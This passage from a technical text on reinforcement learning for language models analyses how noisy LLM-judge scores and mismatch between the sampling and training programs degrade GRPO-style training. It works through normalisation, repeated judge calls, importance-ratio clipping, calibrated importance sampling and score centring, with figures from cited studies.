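A higher learning rate magnifies the judge's errors along with the differences between scores. It would solve the problem if the scores were noise-free and equally flat on every prompt. If the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is 1 with rewards of 10 and 11, but 0.01 with rewards of 10 and 10.01. Restoring an SNR of 1 in the second case would require averaging 10,000 judge calls per response.

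### How often the advantage has the right sign

Suppose the judge's errors follow a normal distribution, and a response's true score is $d$ above the group's average. Ignoring the small error in the group mean, the chance that an average of $K$ independent calls gives it a positive advantage is

$$P(\text{right sign}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d\,\sqrt{K}}{\sigma_{\text{judge}}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table assumes that noise and true spread are equal, so the SNR is 1:

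| True distance from average, in standard deviations | 1 call | 4 calls | 16 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 60% | 69% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 84% | 98% |
| 1 | 84% | 98% | Over 99.9% |

*Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the term for the group mean, which raises the 84 per cent to 86 in groups of eight. The mean includes the response's own error, so subtracting the mean removes a little of that error.

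Most responses lie less than one standard deviation from the average, so the overall figures are worse. If the true scores are also normally distributed, 75 per cent of all advantages have the right sign with one judge call and 85 per cent with four. Sign errors occur mostly on responses close to the average, whose advantages would be small without rescaling.

### How normalisation amplifies noise

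GRPO does rescale them when it divides by the group's standard deviation, even in groups whose scores differ only by chance. Here a judge scores four equally good explanations twice, with an error of a few hundredths of a point:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores, first time | 8.03 | 7.96 | 8.05 | 7.98 |
| Advantages | 0.69 | −1.24 | 1.24 | −0.69 |
| Scores, second time | 7.97 | 8.04 | 7.99 | 8.02 |
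| Advantages | −1.30 | 1.30 | −0.56 | 0.56 |

All four signs change between the two scorings, yet the advantages are as large as if two explanations had been excellent and two terrible. Each response's advantage averages zero over many scorings, so these groups do not mislead the policy in the long run. They do add full-sized noise to the update. In large groups, the share of the average squared advantage that reflects real differences is

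$$\frac{\mathrm{SNR}^2}{1 + \mathrm{SNR}^2}$$

which is 50 per cent at an SNR of 1 and only 1 per cent at an SNR of 0.1.

Rounding scores to integers removes some of this noise and amplifies the rest. Suppose eight equally good responses each have a 90 per cent chance of scoring 8 and a 10 per cent chance of scoring 7. All eight tie in 43 per cent of groups, so their advantages are zero. In another 38 per cent, exactly one response scores 7, and GRPO gives it an advantage of −2.65 even though it is as good as the others.

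### Repeats, rewordings and ties

In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) tested twelve judges on the responses to 5,000 prompts, sampling ten ratings of each response at a temperature of 0.7. A rating matched the response's most common rating 70 to 80 per cent of the time with the most consistent judges, and 40 to 50 per cent of the time with the least consistent. The figures for GPT-6 Astra suggest that newer judges are more consistent, but Yin and colleagues still classed more than 40 per cent of the criteria as unstable during training on HealthBench with gpt-oss-120b as the judge.

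Greedy decoding, in which the judge always outputs its most likely token, makes scores more repeatable, but they can still be wrong. Yin and colleagues found that it lowered agreement with human experts by more than 15 per cent compared with sampling at high reasoning effort. It can also hide noise from tests that score the same text repeatedly. Zheng and colleagues wrote 55 versions of each of 60 group travel plans, changing the wording, layout or order but none of the facts. With greedy decoding, Gemini-3-Flash always gave identical text an identical score, but changing only the order in which one plan discussed its three travellers moved its score from 3.5 to 5.5 out of 10. Across three judges, for the better plans with eight travellers, the variance between versions was 2.6 times the variance between exact repeats.

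Ties are common too. Girrbach and colleagues compared ratings with GPT-4's preferences between pairs of responses. On a scale of 1 to 5, the judges tied 43 to 69 per cent of the pairs, and on a scale of 1 to 10 they tied 23 to 48 per cent. A finer scale removes ties, but it does not always add information, as two of the judges show:

| Judge | Scale | Right order, % | Tied, % | Wrong order, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
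| Llama 70B | 1 to 5 | 50.1 | 42.5 | 7.4 |
| Llama 70B | 1 to 10 | 61.2 | 27.1 | 11.7 |
| Llama 8B | 1 to 5 | 32.5 | 42.8 | 24.7 |
| Llama 8B | 1 to 10 | 42.6 | 22.9 | 34.5 |

When the finer scale let the judges break ties, the larger judge's correct orderings rose by 11 points and its wrong orderings by 4. The smaller judge's correct and wrong orderings each rose by 10 points, so it broke ties no better than chance.

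#### Do fewer ties make better policies?

Zhang, Li and colleagues tested this in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026). They trained two small policies, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, on medical and scientific questions, using GRPO with groups of eight responses. The rubric rewards came from either a 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge or the stronger gpt-oss-20b. A larger model, gpt-oss-120b, graded the trained policies.

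Replacing true-or-false verdicts on each criterion with ratings from 0 to 10 reduced the share of tied pairs in all eight combinations of policy, judge and subject. The ratings produced the better policy in seven of eight comparisons with gpt-oss-20b as the judge, but in only three of eight with the small judge. This fits the table above, where only the larger judge made good use of the finer scale. The ratings from gpt-oss-20b were less accurate than its true-or-false verdicts when measured against the consensus of three stronger models, so the gain probably came from finer distinctions.

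Other changes to the protocol show how loose the link is. The next table gives results for Qwen3-1.7B, with scores on two test sets for each subject:

| Judge and protocol | Subject | Tied pairs, % | Groups with no spread, % | Test scores, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, critique before verdict | Medicine | 34.8 | 6.2 | 26.1 and 32.1 |
| gpt-oss-20b, verdict only | Medicine | 69.4 | 38.8 | 26.2 and 32.3 |
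| Qwen 3B, one criterion per call | Science | 26.3 | 2.6 | 55.8 and 51.6 |
| Qwen 3B, all criteria in one call | Science | 63.6 | 33.8 | 54.7 and 49.4 |

In medicine, dropping the critique doubled the share of ties and left more than a third of groups without any signal, but the policy was no worse. In science, a similar loss of signal lowered the policy's score by one or two points, but the judge's verdicts had also become less accurate. The tie rates cover only the first 80 steps of one run, so they may not describe all of training. A tie only wastes a comparison, but a wrong ordering pushes the policy in the wrong direction, and the tie rate doesn't measure how many orderings are wrong.

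### Reducing the noise

#### Expected scores

Averaging the score over the judge's token probabilities removes the randomness of drawing a single score and nearly all ties. On the preference benchmarks of Girrbach and colleagues, these expected scores matched or beat generated ten-point ratings for most judges, with gains of up to 5 percentage points in average accuracy. The researchers broke ties at random. The probability that the judge answers "yes" when asked whether a response is good worked about as well for ordering pairs, but was much worse at reproducing graded ratings because most of the probabilities were close to 0 or 1.

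The method costs nothing extra, but if the judge reasons first, only repeated calls can average over differences in its reasoning.

#### Repeated calls

Averaging $K$ independent calls divides the judge's variance by $K$. For a yes-or-no criterion, let $\phi$ be the correlation between two verdicts on the same response. Yin and colleagues use a formula from psychological testing for the share of the variance in the averaged verdicts that comes from real differences:

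$$\rho_K = \frac{K\phi}{1 + (K-1)\phi}$$

With $\phi = 0.3$, this share is 0.30 for one call, 0.56 for three, 0.68 for five and 0.75 for seven, so each extra call helps less than the one before.

The RAR² method uses the repeated verdicts to decide which criteria to trust. For each prompt, the judge grades 16 responses five times. A statistical model then estimates, for each criterion, the probability that $\rho_5$ is at least one half, meaning that real differences are at least as large as the remaining noise. If that probability is below 0.55, the software drops the criterion for the whole group. It always keeps criteria worth 8 points or more and criteria with insufficient evidence.

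The table shows the HealthBench scores of Qwen3-4B after training with different treatments of the criteria:

| Treatment of criteria | Score, % |
|---|---|
| Keep all | 46.2 |
| Drop as many as RAR², at random | 43.1 |
| RAR², threshold 0.40 | 46.7 |
| RAR², threshold 0.55 | 49.7 |
| RAR², threshold 0.70 | 44.6 |

The run that kept every criterion also averaged repeated verdicts, so the improvement comes from dropping unreliable criteria, not from averaging. The size of the improvement depends on the threshold. At 0.40 the method dropped under 2 per cent of criteria and helped little, while at 0.70 it dropped 26 per cent and made results worse. Blind comparisons by human experts support the default setting. The experts preferred the RAR² policy's answer on 72 of 100 health questions and the other policy's on 9. In finance and law, they preferred the RAR² policy's answer on 79 questions and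 the other policy's on 18.

The benefit levelled off at five calls. Going from five calls to seven, a 40 per cent increase, changed scores by at most 0.54 points and made them worse in three of four settings. The calls can run in parallel, so they need not slow training much, but five calls still take five times the judging compute of one.

That compute could go to more responses instead. Let $a$ be the gradient variance that comes from sampling a response and $n$ the variance that one judge call adds, and let generating a response cost $c_g$ and judging it once cost $c_j$. With no division by the standard deviation, the number of calls that gives the least variance for a fixed budget is

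$$K = \sqrt{\frac{n\,c_g}{a\,c_j}}$$

If noise and signal are equal, one judge call per response is best when judging costs as much as generating, and three are best when generating costs nine times as much. With an expensive reasoning judge, scoring more responses once each is therefore often a better use of money than repeating calls, unless the judge is very noisy or the method, like RAR², requires repeated calls to identify which criteria are reliable.

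#### Correcting for known error rates

A yes-or-no judge makes two kinds of error. Let $\rho^+$ be the chance that it passes a wrong answer and $\rho^-$ the chance that it fails a correct one. If these rates are the same for all responses to a prompt, the average observed reward is

$$\rho^+ + (1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-)\,r$$

where $r$ is the true reward of 0 or 1. With $\rho^+ = 0.1$ and $\rho^- = 0.2$, the errors shrink the average gradient to 70 per cent of its proper size, in addition to making it noisier. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, undo the shrinkage by replacing the observed reward $\tilde r$ with

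$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - \rho^+}{1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-}$$

A pass now counts as 1.29 and a fail as −0.14, so the average reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, as it should be.

They estimated the error rates of existing reward models on about 1,500 labelled examples, then trained small policies on school mathematics with Dr. GRPO. One reward model rarely passed wrong answers but failed 39 per cent of correct ones. With that model, the correction raised accuracy from 52.5 to 59.2 per cent for Llama-3.2-1B and from 70.9 to 73.2 per cent for Qwen3-0.6B. On coding problems the gains were 0.1 and 1.5 points.

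The explanation for these gains is doubtful. The experiments used one pair of error rates for all prompts, so after the group mean cancels $\rho^+$, the correction only multiplies every advantage by the same constant, as a larger reward weight would. Because the loss also contained a KL penalty, this scaling in effect weakened the penalty. In a test with artificial errors, Llama-3.2-1B reached 71.0 per cent with the correction and 65.7 per cent with perfect rewards. Removing the effects of errors cannot explain why the correction did better than perfect rewards, but a weaker penalty could.

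Under GRPO, the plain correction has no effect, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels any constant factor. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore divide by an estimate of what the standard deviation would be without errors, which changes how much each prompt counts. Accuracy rose from 76.5 to 79.1 per cent with one reward model and from 72.4 to 75.2 with another. But in the same experiment, the plain correction changed accuracy by −3.7 and +0.8 points, although it should have left the update essentially unchanged. Differences between runs may therefore be as large as the reported gains. The correction is better justified when error rates differ between prompts, since it would then restore their relative weights, but the experiments did not test that case.

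#### Scaling by the batch

REINFORCE++ divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which keeps small differences small. If half the groups in a batch have a standard deviation of 1 and the other half are like the four equally good explanations above, the largest advantage among those explanations falls from 1.24 to about 0.06.

The evidence that this improves training is mixed. Li, Jiang and colleagues trained models to recommend films, books and music, using requests on Reddit that several people had answered. The standard method rewards a list of recommendations only for titles that appear in one randomly chosen reply. The choice of reply, rather than the quality of the list, accounted for 85 per cent of the variance of the advantages on the film data. Across ten combinations of model and dataset, group scaling did better in six and batch scaling in four, mostly by less than half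 a point.

Those rewards were 0 or 1, so the standard deviation in a group of eight with mixed rewards is always between 0.33 and 0.5, and group scaling never divides by a very small number. With averaged votes, the standard deviation can be much smaller. If one person in forty named a title, a list that includes it earns 1/40, and dividing by the group's standard deviation can make this single vote count as much as all forty. One run with averaged votes and group scaling diverged, although another trained normally after the team added a control on list length. Graded judge scores can also have a very small standard deviation within a group, so batch scaling may help them more than it helped the 0-or-1 rewards.

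Removing the noise at its source worked better. When the team rewarded titles from any of the replies and sampled each request equally, training reached the standard method's validation result in 25 to 53 per cent as many steps. The gap mostly narrowed with much longer training, so in these experiments the noise mainly slowed training.

#### Probes

A probe is a small trained function that computes a score from the judge's internal activations, so the judge doesn't have to write a score. Girrbach and colleagues give the judge the prompt and response, take the activations at the position where the rating would come, and train a linear function to predict quality from them. The probe always gives the same response the same score, and ties between responses are rare.

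Probes helped most when the judge's output probabilities were unreliable. Prometheus, a model trained as a judge, did not follow the prompts for expected scores or yes-or-no answers, but a probe could still extract useful scores from its activations. Qwen3-14B's expected scores were also poor, and a probe improved on them. These results come from preference benchmarks, which do not test how well a score stays accurate when a policy trains against it. A probe learns from stored labels, so it can become outdated, as a reward model can.

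### Errors that repetition cannot remove

Averaging reduces only the errors that change from call to call. As Zheng and colleagues point out, the average of many calls approaches the judge's typical score, which may differ from the one its designers wanted. For example, if explanation A is 0.3 points better than B, but B is longer and the judge adds 0.5 points for length, B scores 0.2 points higher on average. If each score also has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5, a single call wrongly puts B ahead 61 per cent of the time, and averaging 16 calls raises this to 87 per cent. The SNR also improves, because the judge's preference for length is part of the signal it measures.

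Consistent errors need remedies aimed at their causes, such as comparing each pair in both orders when position matters. A criterion's position in a rubric can matter too. When Zhang and colleagues gave the 3-billion-weight judge all the criteria in one call, it passed more of them than in separate calls, and the increase was larger for criteria early or midway through the list than for those near the end. The stronger judge's verdicts changed much less. Separate calls avoid the problem but require more computation.

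Comparison with human experts can reveal biases that repeated scoring misses, and Chen and colleagues treat it as the real test of a reward. In Yin and colleagues' comparison for finance and law, agreement between gpt-oss-120b's training signal and expert labels rose from 72 to 96 per cent with RAR². The method dropped only 15 per cent of the items, too few to account for the whole improvement. However, the two figures are not strictly comparable, because the experts could answer "drop" only when labelling items for RAR².

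In the travel-planning experiments, part of the error arose because the judge had to weigh the travellers' needs against each other while scoring a plan, and its weights shifted with the wording. Zheng and colleagues instead fixed the weights from the travellers' requests before scoring, giving more weight to travellers whose needs were harder to meet, and had the judge assess the plan separately for each traveller. A 30-billion-parameter policy trained on this reward scored 7.07 for how well its plans served the group, compared with 6.50 for one trained on a single overall score. A rubric of general qualities, such as a realistic timetable, also gave much steadier scores than the overall judgement, with about half the variance between rewordings for groups of eight. But it did not measure how well a plan served each traveller, and the policy trained on it scored 6.31.

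## Why do runs collapse when the sampling and training policies differ?

The sampling and training programs assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens, which adds a small bias to each update. If the bias keeps pointing in the same direction, it can build up over hundreds of steps until the policy stops working.

A run that collapses typically makes normal progress for a long time before its gradient norm (the length of the gradient vector) surges. The training reward then falls, whereas in reward hacking it keeps rising. *FP8-RL* (Qiu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a run on a 30-billion-parameter model that trained stably for about 500 steps. The gradient norm then jumped from about 0.3 to 1.75, the model's choice of tokens became much more random, and accuracy and response length dropped quickly.

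These symptoms can have more than one cause. Qiu and colleagues traced that collapse to gradients that overflowed an 8-bit number format, and a format with a wider range prevented it. In *Beyond Precision*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) saw a similar collapse at around step 300 in a 4-billion-parameter model that did not use 8-bit numbers. Its accuracy fell just as the gap between the two programs' probabilities began to widen.

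### How the policies come apart

Reusing a batch creates the simplest difference between the sampling and training policies. PPO and GRPO often split a batch of responses into several parts and make one update with each, so every update after the first uses responses from a slightly older policy.

Asynchronous generation keeps all the processors busy by sampling while the weights change, but this creates a larger gap between the sampling and training policies. A long response may then contain tokens from several versions of the policy. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) notes that the problem is worst for agents, since some episodes finish in minutes and others take hours or days.

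Training-inference mismatch remains even when the sampling and training programs have the same weights. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. In one 4-bit format, $(0.5 + 0.5) + 2$ equals 3 but $0.5 + (0.5 + 2)$ equals 2. The sampling program produces one token at a time and the training program processes a whole response at once, so they add numbers in different orders.

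Most of the resulting differences are tiny, but a few are large. In an experiment with Qwen3-1.7B, *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) found tokens whose log-probabilities differed by nearly 1, so one program gave the token almost three times the probability that the other did. With a larger model, the sampling program generated "The problem states that", while the training program's most likely token after "states" was a colon with line breaks.

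Mixture-of-experts models are especially vulnerable. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. When two experts have nearly equal scores, a rounding error can change which one the router picks, and this affects every later layer.

Developers tolerate the mismatch because fast sampling saves time. Qiu and colleagues sampled with 8-bit numbers, which sped up generation by 10 to 20 per cent for an 8-billion-parameter model and 30 to 50 per cent for a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model.

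### Importance ratios

The standard correction is an importance ratio between the trained policy $\pi_\theta$ and the policy $\mu$ that produced the sample. Systems can use a separate ratio for each token or the product of those ratios over the whole response:

$$r_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\mu(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}, \qquad w = \prod_{t} r_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}$$

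Han and Hu explain that multiplying a response's gradient by the sequence ratio $w$ gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the expected reward. Token ratios correct for the choice of each token but not for the probability of reaching the text before it, so they give the gradient of a substitute objective, in which the trained policy generates one token and the sampler generates everything before and after it.

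The two gradients are equal when the sampling and training policies are identical, and close when the policies are similar. When the policies differ more, improving the surrogate objective only guarantees progress over the sampling policy. If the mismatch has already made the sampling policy worse than the training policy, an update can produce a policy that is better than the sampling policy but worse than the current training policy.

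#### How the variance grows

Sequence ratios are unbiased, but they become very noisy in long responses. Suppose the logarithms of the token ratios are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.01, so that most ratios are within 1 or 2 per cent of 1. Variances add, so after $T$ tokens the logarithm of the sequence ratio has a standard deviation of

$$\sigma = 0.01\sqrt{T}$$

The sum is approximately normal, and the average weight has to be 1. The effective share of the sample, meaning the fraction of the responses that would be as informative if they all had equal weight, is then

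$$\frac{(\mathbb{E}[w])^2}{\mathbb{E}[w^2]} = e^{-\sigma^2}$$

| Tokens | Standard deviation of $\log w$ | Effective share of the sample | Typical (median) weight | Weight exceeded by 1 response in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 90% | 0.95 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 37% | 0.61 | 13 |
| 40,000 | 2 | 2% | 0.14 | 65 |

When responses are 40,000 tokens long, a batch of 1,000 is worth about as much as 18 equally weighted responses, because a few with very large weights dominate the update. The variance of a single token's ratio is only about 0.0001, so many systems use token-level correction despite its bias.

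Real token ratios are less well behaved than this. *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) models the mismatch as a small error of at most $\epsilon$ in each logit. For a token with probability $p$, the error in the log-probability is then at most about $2\epsilon(1-p)$, so it is close to zero for likely tokens but can be larger for rare ones.

The errors on rare tokens that appear in responses also tend to be overestimates, because the sampler chooses a token more often when it overestimates that token's probability. Li and colleagues remove from both policies any token less than about two millionths as likely as the top token. This slightly changes the objective but avoids the least reliable ratios.

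### Ways to limit the ratios

Most systems limit the ratios and accept some bias in return. It helps to separate the change caused by training from the mismatch between the programs:

$$r_t = \underbrace{\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{old}}}}_{\text{update ratio}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{\mu}}_{\text{mismatch ratio}}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the training program's probability for the token, calculated with the weights the sampler used. PPO clipping was designed for the update ratio, while truncation, masking and calibrated importance sampling are usually applied to the mismatch ratio.

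| Control | What it does | Bias it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| PPO clipping | Stops a token's gradient once its ratio has moved far enough in the direction the advantage favours | Ignores tokens that have already moved |
| Asymmetric clipping | Does the same, with more room for increases than for decreases | Ignores fewer of the tokens whose probability is rising |
| GSPO | Clips one averaged ratio for the whole response | Barely corrects the sampling difference and drops whole responses |
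| CISPO | Clips the weight but keeps every token's gradient | Gives the wrong weight to tokens with extreme ratios |
| Truncation | Caps the weight at a fixed number | Gives too little weight to tokens the sampler underestimates |
| Masking | Drops tokens or responses with extreme ratios | Ignores the places where the policies disagree most |
| Calibrated importance sampling | Caps the weight more tightly for likely tokens | Gives too little weight where the disagreement is unusually large |

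#### Clipping

With a clipping limit of 0.2, PPO sets a token's gradient to zero if its advantage is positive and its ratio is above 1.2, or if its advantage is negative and its ratio is below 0.8. This stops one batch from changing a token's probability too much. Clipping does not limit a large ratio when the advantage is negative, so a ratio of 10 still multiplies that token's gradient by 10.

DAPO sets a higher clipping limit for increases in a token's probability than for decreases. Zhang and colleagues, for example, use 0.28 and 0.2. A token with a probability of 0.01 can then rise to 0.0128 before its gradient stops, instead of the 0.012 allowed by a limit of 0.2.

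Ratios are a poor guide to how much the policy has changed. Raising a token's probability from 0.01 to 0.013 exceeds either limit, while lowering another token's from 0.9 to 0.75 is allowed, even though it moves 50 times as much probability. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) therefore bases the mask on an estimate of how far apart the two distributions are.

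CISPO, which *MiniMax-M1* (2025) introduced, clips the ratio and then uses it as a fixed weight on the token's gradient. Unlike PPO, it never drops a token completely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as trading some bias for lower variance. When the MiniMax team trained Qwen2.5-32B on mathematics problems, CISPO matched DAPO's accuracy in half the steps.

#### One ratio per response

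Group sequence policy optimization (GSPO) gives every token in a response the same ratio. *HISPO* (2026) writes it as the geometric mean of the token ratios:

$$s = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right)^{1/T} = w^{1/T}$$

GSPO's averaging eliminates almost all of the variance, but also most of the correction. If a 10,000-token response has a sequence ratio of 2.72, GSPO's ratio is only 1.0001. This ratio must therefore have its main effect through clipping, which removes whole responses whose average ratio is too far from 1.

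*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) supports this explanation with an experiment that trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model using GSPO-style clipping, with and without the ratio as a weight. The learning curves mostly overlapped. *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) adds that using the same ratio for every token obscures differences between tokens, and that GSPO often needs tight clipping limits, which can slow learning.

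#### Truncation, masking and calibration

Truncated importance sampling replaces a mismatch ratio $k$ with $\min(k, C)$, where $C$ is often 2. Masked importance sampling sets a token's weight to zero if its ratio is outside an allowed range. Either rule can also apply to a whole response. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) favours rejecting whole responses, because limiting individual tokens' weights cannot control the largest difference between the policies.

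Calibrated importance sampling (CIS) comes from Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training—Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*. It starts by separating the size of the disagreement from the probability of the token. If $p$ is the training program's probability for the token and $\varepsilon$ is the difference between the two programs' log-odds, then

$$k = p + (1-p)\,e^{\varepsilon}$$

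The same disagreement changes the ratio much more for an unlikely token than for a likely one. If $e^\varepsilon = 5$, the ratio is 4.6 for a token with probability 0.1 and only 1.04 for one with probability 0.99. Yu and colleagues measured $\varepsilon$ on a mixture-of-experts model and found that its distribution hardly depended on the token's probability, so a disagreement of a given size is about equally unusual for likely and unlikely tokens.

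CIS limits $e^\varepsilon$ to $1 + \lambda$, which is the same as using the weight

$$\min\big(k,\; 1 + \lambda(1-p)\big)$$

With the recommended $\lambda$ of 2.3, the cap is 3.07 for a token with a probability of 0.1 and 1.023 for one with a probability of 0.99. Truncation at 2 would cut the first token's weight more and leave the second token's weight unchanged. Yu and colleagues also keep $1-p$ at or above 0.005 in the formula, because rounding in the stored probabilities would otherwise affect the cap. Without that floor, average accuracy for one model fell from 34.8 to 29.0 per cent.

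CIS has no lower limit because small ratios cause little variance. During training, ratios above 1 accounted for 99.96 per cent of the variance in the weights. Raising small weights as well as capping large ones reduced accuracy to 6.0 per cent, below the 28.9 per cent the model scored before training.

The next table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks after training on school mathematics, in per cent:

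| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 31.0 | 35.8 | 68.3 |
| Exact token ratio | 32.5 | 35.5 | 68.7 |
| Truncation | 31.4 | 36.0 | 69.1 |
| Token masking (IcePop) | 34.2 | 36.7 | 69.0 |
| GSPO | 28.9 | 36.5 | 69.2 |
| CIS | 34.8 | 37.2 | 69.9 |

CIS had the highest average on all three models, but it led the next-best method by only 0.4 to 0.7 points. Each average covers three runs, and the standard deviation between runs was often about as large as that lead. The results are stronger evidence for correcting the mismatch than for choosing CIS over simple masking.

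### When a constant reward moves the policy

Limiting the ratios has another drawback. With exact ratios, adding the same number to every reward leaves the expected gradient unchanged. Han and Hu show that this no longer holds once a system truncates, masks or clips the ratios.

The earlier example with two responses makes the problem visible. Suppose the trained policy gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each, but the sampler writes B only 20 per cent of the time. The exact ratios are 0.625 for A and 2.5 for B, and truncation at 2 lowers B's ratio to 2. B's reward is one point higher than A's, so the true gradient is 0.25. The table shows the average estimate under each correction, with no baseline:

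| Correction | Rewards 0 and 1 | Rewards 10 and 11 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | −2.90 |
| Exact ratio | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Truncation at 2 | 0.20 | −0.30 |
| Score centring | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Truncation at 2 with score centring | 0.21 | 0.21 |

Truncation does little harm when the rewards are 0 and 1, but adding 10 to both reverses the direction of the update. The gradient of the log-probability, also called the score, is 0.5 for B and −0.5 for A. Weighted by the exact ratios, the scores average zero. With truncation, the average is

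$$0.2 \times 2 \times 0.5 \;+\; 0.8 \times 0.625 \times (-0.5) = -0.05$$

so an extra reward of 10 adds −0.5 to the gradient.

#### Drift

With no correction, the average score is −0.3, which is the sampler's probability for B minus the trained policy's. Any constant positive reward therefore pulls the trained policy towards the sampler, even though it doesn't indicate which response is better. Marek and Ryabinin call this pull "drift".

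The sampler is a copy of the trained policy with an error added. When the policy moves towards the sampler, the next copy is made from the updated policy, and the error shifts it further in the same direction. The policy can therefore keep moving indefinitely. Imitating a fixed model would be fairly harmless, because the policy could match the model and stop.

Marek and Ryabinin tested this by adding a small, fixed error to the sampler's weights. Training was least stable with rewards of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and most stable when they subtracted the group mean from each reward. This fits the explanation, since subtracting the mean brings the average reward to zero and so reduces the pull.

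#### Why the group mean is not enough

If each response has a single sequence ratio, the group mean solves the problem. In the two-response example, comparing each reward with the average of the others gives an estimate of 0.21 under truncation, whether the rewards are 0 and 1 or 10 and 11. Han and Hu prove that this works for any limit on sequence ratios.

It generally fails for token ratios, because the average weighted score depends on the text so far. Suppose the first token of a response determines whether the answer is correct, the policy gets it right half the time, and the second token doesn't affect the reward. The two policies disagree about the second token after a correct start, as they did about A and B above, and agree after a wrong start.

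With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and a baseline of 0.5, the second token adds an average of

$$0.5 \times 0.5 \times (-0.05) = -0.0125$$

to the gradient. Nothing cancels this, so training changes the policy's choice of a token that has no effect on the reward. The baseline makes the average advantage zero over the whole group, but correct starts still have a positive advantage and wrong starts a negative one. An accurate critic would remove the bias by giving each point in the response its own baseline.

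#### Score centring

Score centring removes the bias without a critic. Instead of adjusting the reward, it subtracts the average score that the sampler would produce at that point in the response:

$$\tilde s_t = \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_t) - \sum_v \mu(v)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(v)$$

All the probabilities depend on the prompt and the text so far, and the sum covers every token $v$ in the vocabulary. The centred scores average zero under the sampler, so a constant reward no longer has any effect. When the ratios are truncated or masked, the method subtracts the average of the weighted scores instead.

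Storing the sampler's probability for every possible token would take too much memory, so Marek and Ryabinin store only the 128 most likely tokens and estimate the rest from the trained policy. Their runs took less than 1 per cent longer than runs without centring.

Score centring alone does not recover the true gradient, because it still measures the relationship between reward and score on the sampler's responses. In the table, it gives 0.16 instead of 0.25, and combining it with truncation gives 0.21. Han and Hu recommend score centring whenever a system limits token ratios, with or without a group mean, but consider it redundant when a system uses sequence ratios with a group mean.

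In Marek and Ryabinin's experiments, the type of mismatch affected which methods worked. They trained Qwen3-0.6B on arithmetic puzzles with a sampler that either used 8-bit integers or received new weights only once every 64 steps. Runs with PPO or DAPO clipping collapsed with the 8-bit sampler but not with the old weights. Score centring was among the best methods with the 8-bit sampler, and combining it with truncation or masking worked best with the old weights.

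Another experiment trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on mathematics. With an ordinary 8-bit floating-point sampler, even the uncorrected run stayed stable for 800 steps. With an 8-bit integer sampler and a 4-bit key-value cache, score centring reached a training accuracy of 30 per cent, truncation reached 12 per cent, and every other method stayed below 5 per cent.

Score centring worked without importance ratios, which is strong evidence that drift can cause collapse when the mismatch is severe. Marek and Ryabinin chose extreme conditions because milder ones showed no clear differences in the runs their budget allowed. They expect mild mismatch to cause the same problem in longer runs, but did not test this.

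### Testing the rival explanations

Researchers have blamed collapse on numerical mismatch, on noisy gradients combined with too high a learning rate, and on the choice of number format. Each of the following experiments changes one of these factors:

| Change | What stays the same | Effect on collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Make the sampler's probabilities match exactly | Model, data and training method | Prevented it |
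| Lower the learning rate during the run | Both programs and their number formats | Prevented it |
| Use a more precise 16-bit format | Both programs and the learning rate | Did not prevent it |
| Train in 8 bits to match an 8-bit sampler | The sampler's format | Prevented it |

#### Removing the mismatch

The zero-mismatch study built a sampling program called VeXact, which uses the same model code as the training program and always adds numbers in the same order, so the two programs give identical probabilities. The study compared VeXact with vLLM, a widely used sampling program, and made only one update per batch so that reused responses could not affect the result.

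On the 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, the vLLM run improved for 280 steps. Its training reward then fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its reward on AIME 2024 fell from 0.293 to 0.067. The VeXact run kept improving, reaching a training reward of 0.753 and an AIME 2024 reward of 0.534. A smaller model without experts was also much more stable with VeXact. Since only the sampling program differed, the mismatch must have caused the collapse in these runs.

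The team also trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO, making several updates per batch. With VeXact, the training reward stayed at around 0.93. When the training program recalculated the old probabilities, as many systems do, the reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 in the first 650 steps and eventually to almost zero. When the program instead used the probabilities vLLM had recorded, the reward still fell to about 0.4.

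Recalculating the probabilities makes PPO's ratio compare two versions of the training program's policy, so the ratio doesn't measure the mismatch between the sampling and training policies. Engineers can therefore miss the problem. KL estimates based on that ratio looked normal for the first 700 steps, while the reward was already falling.

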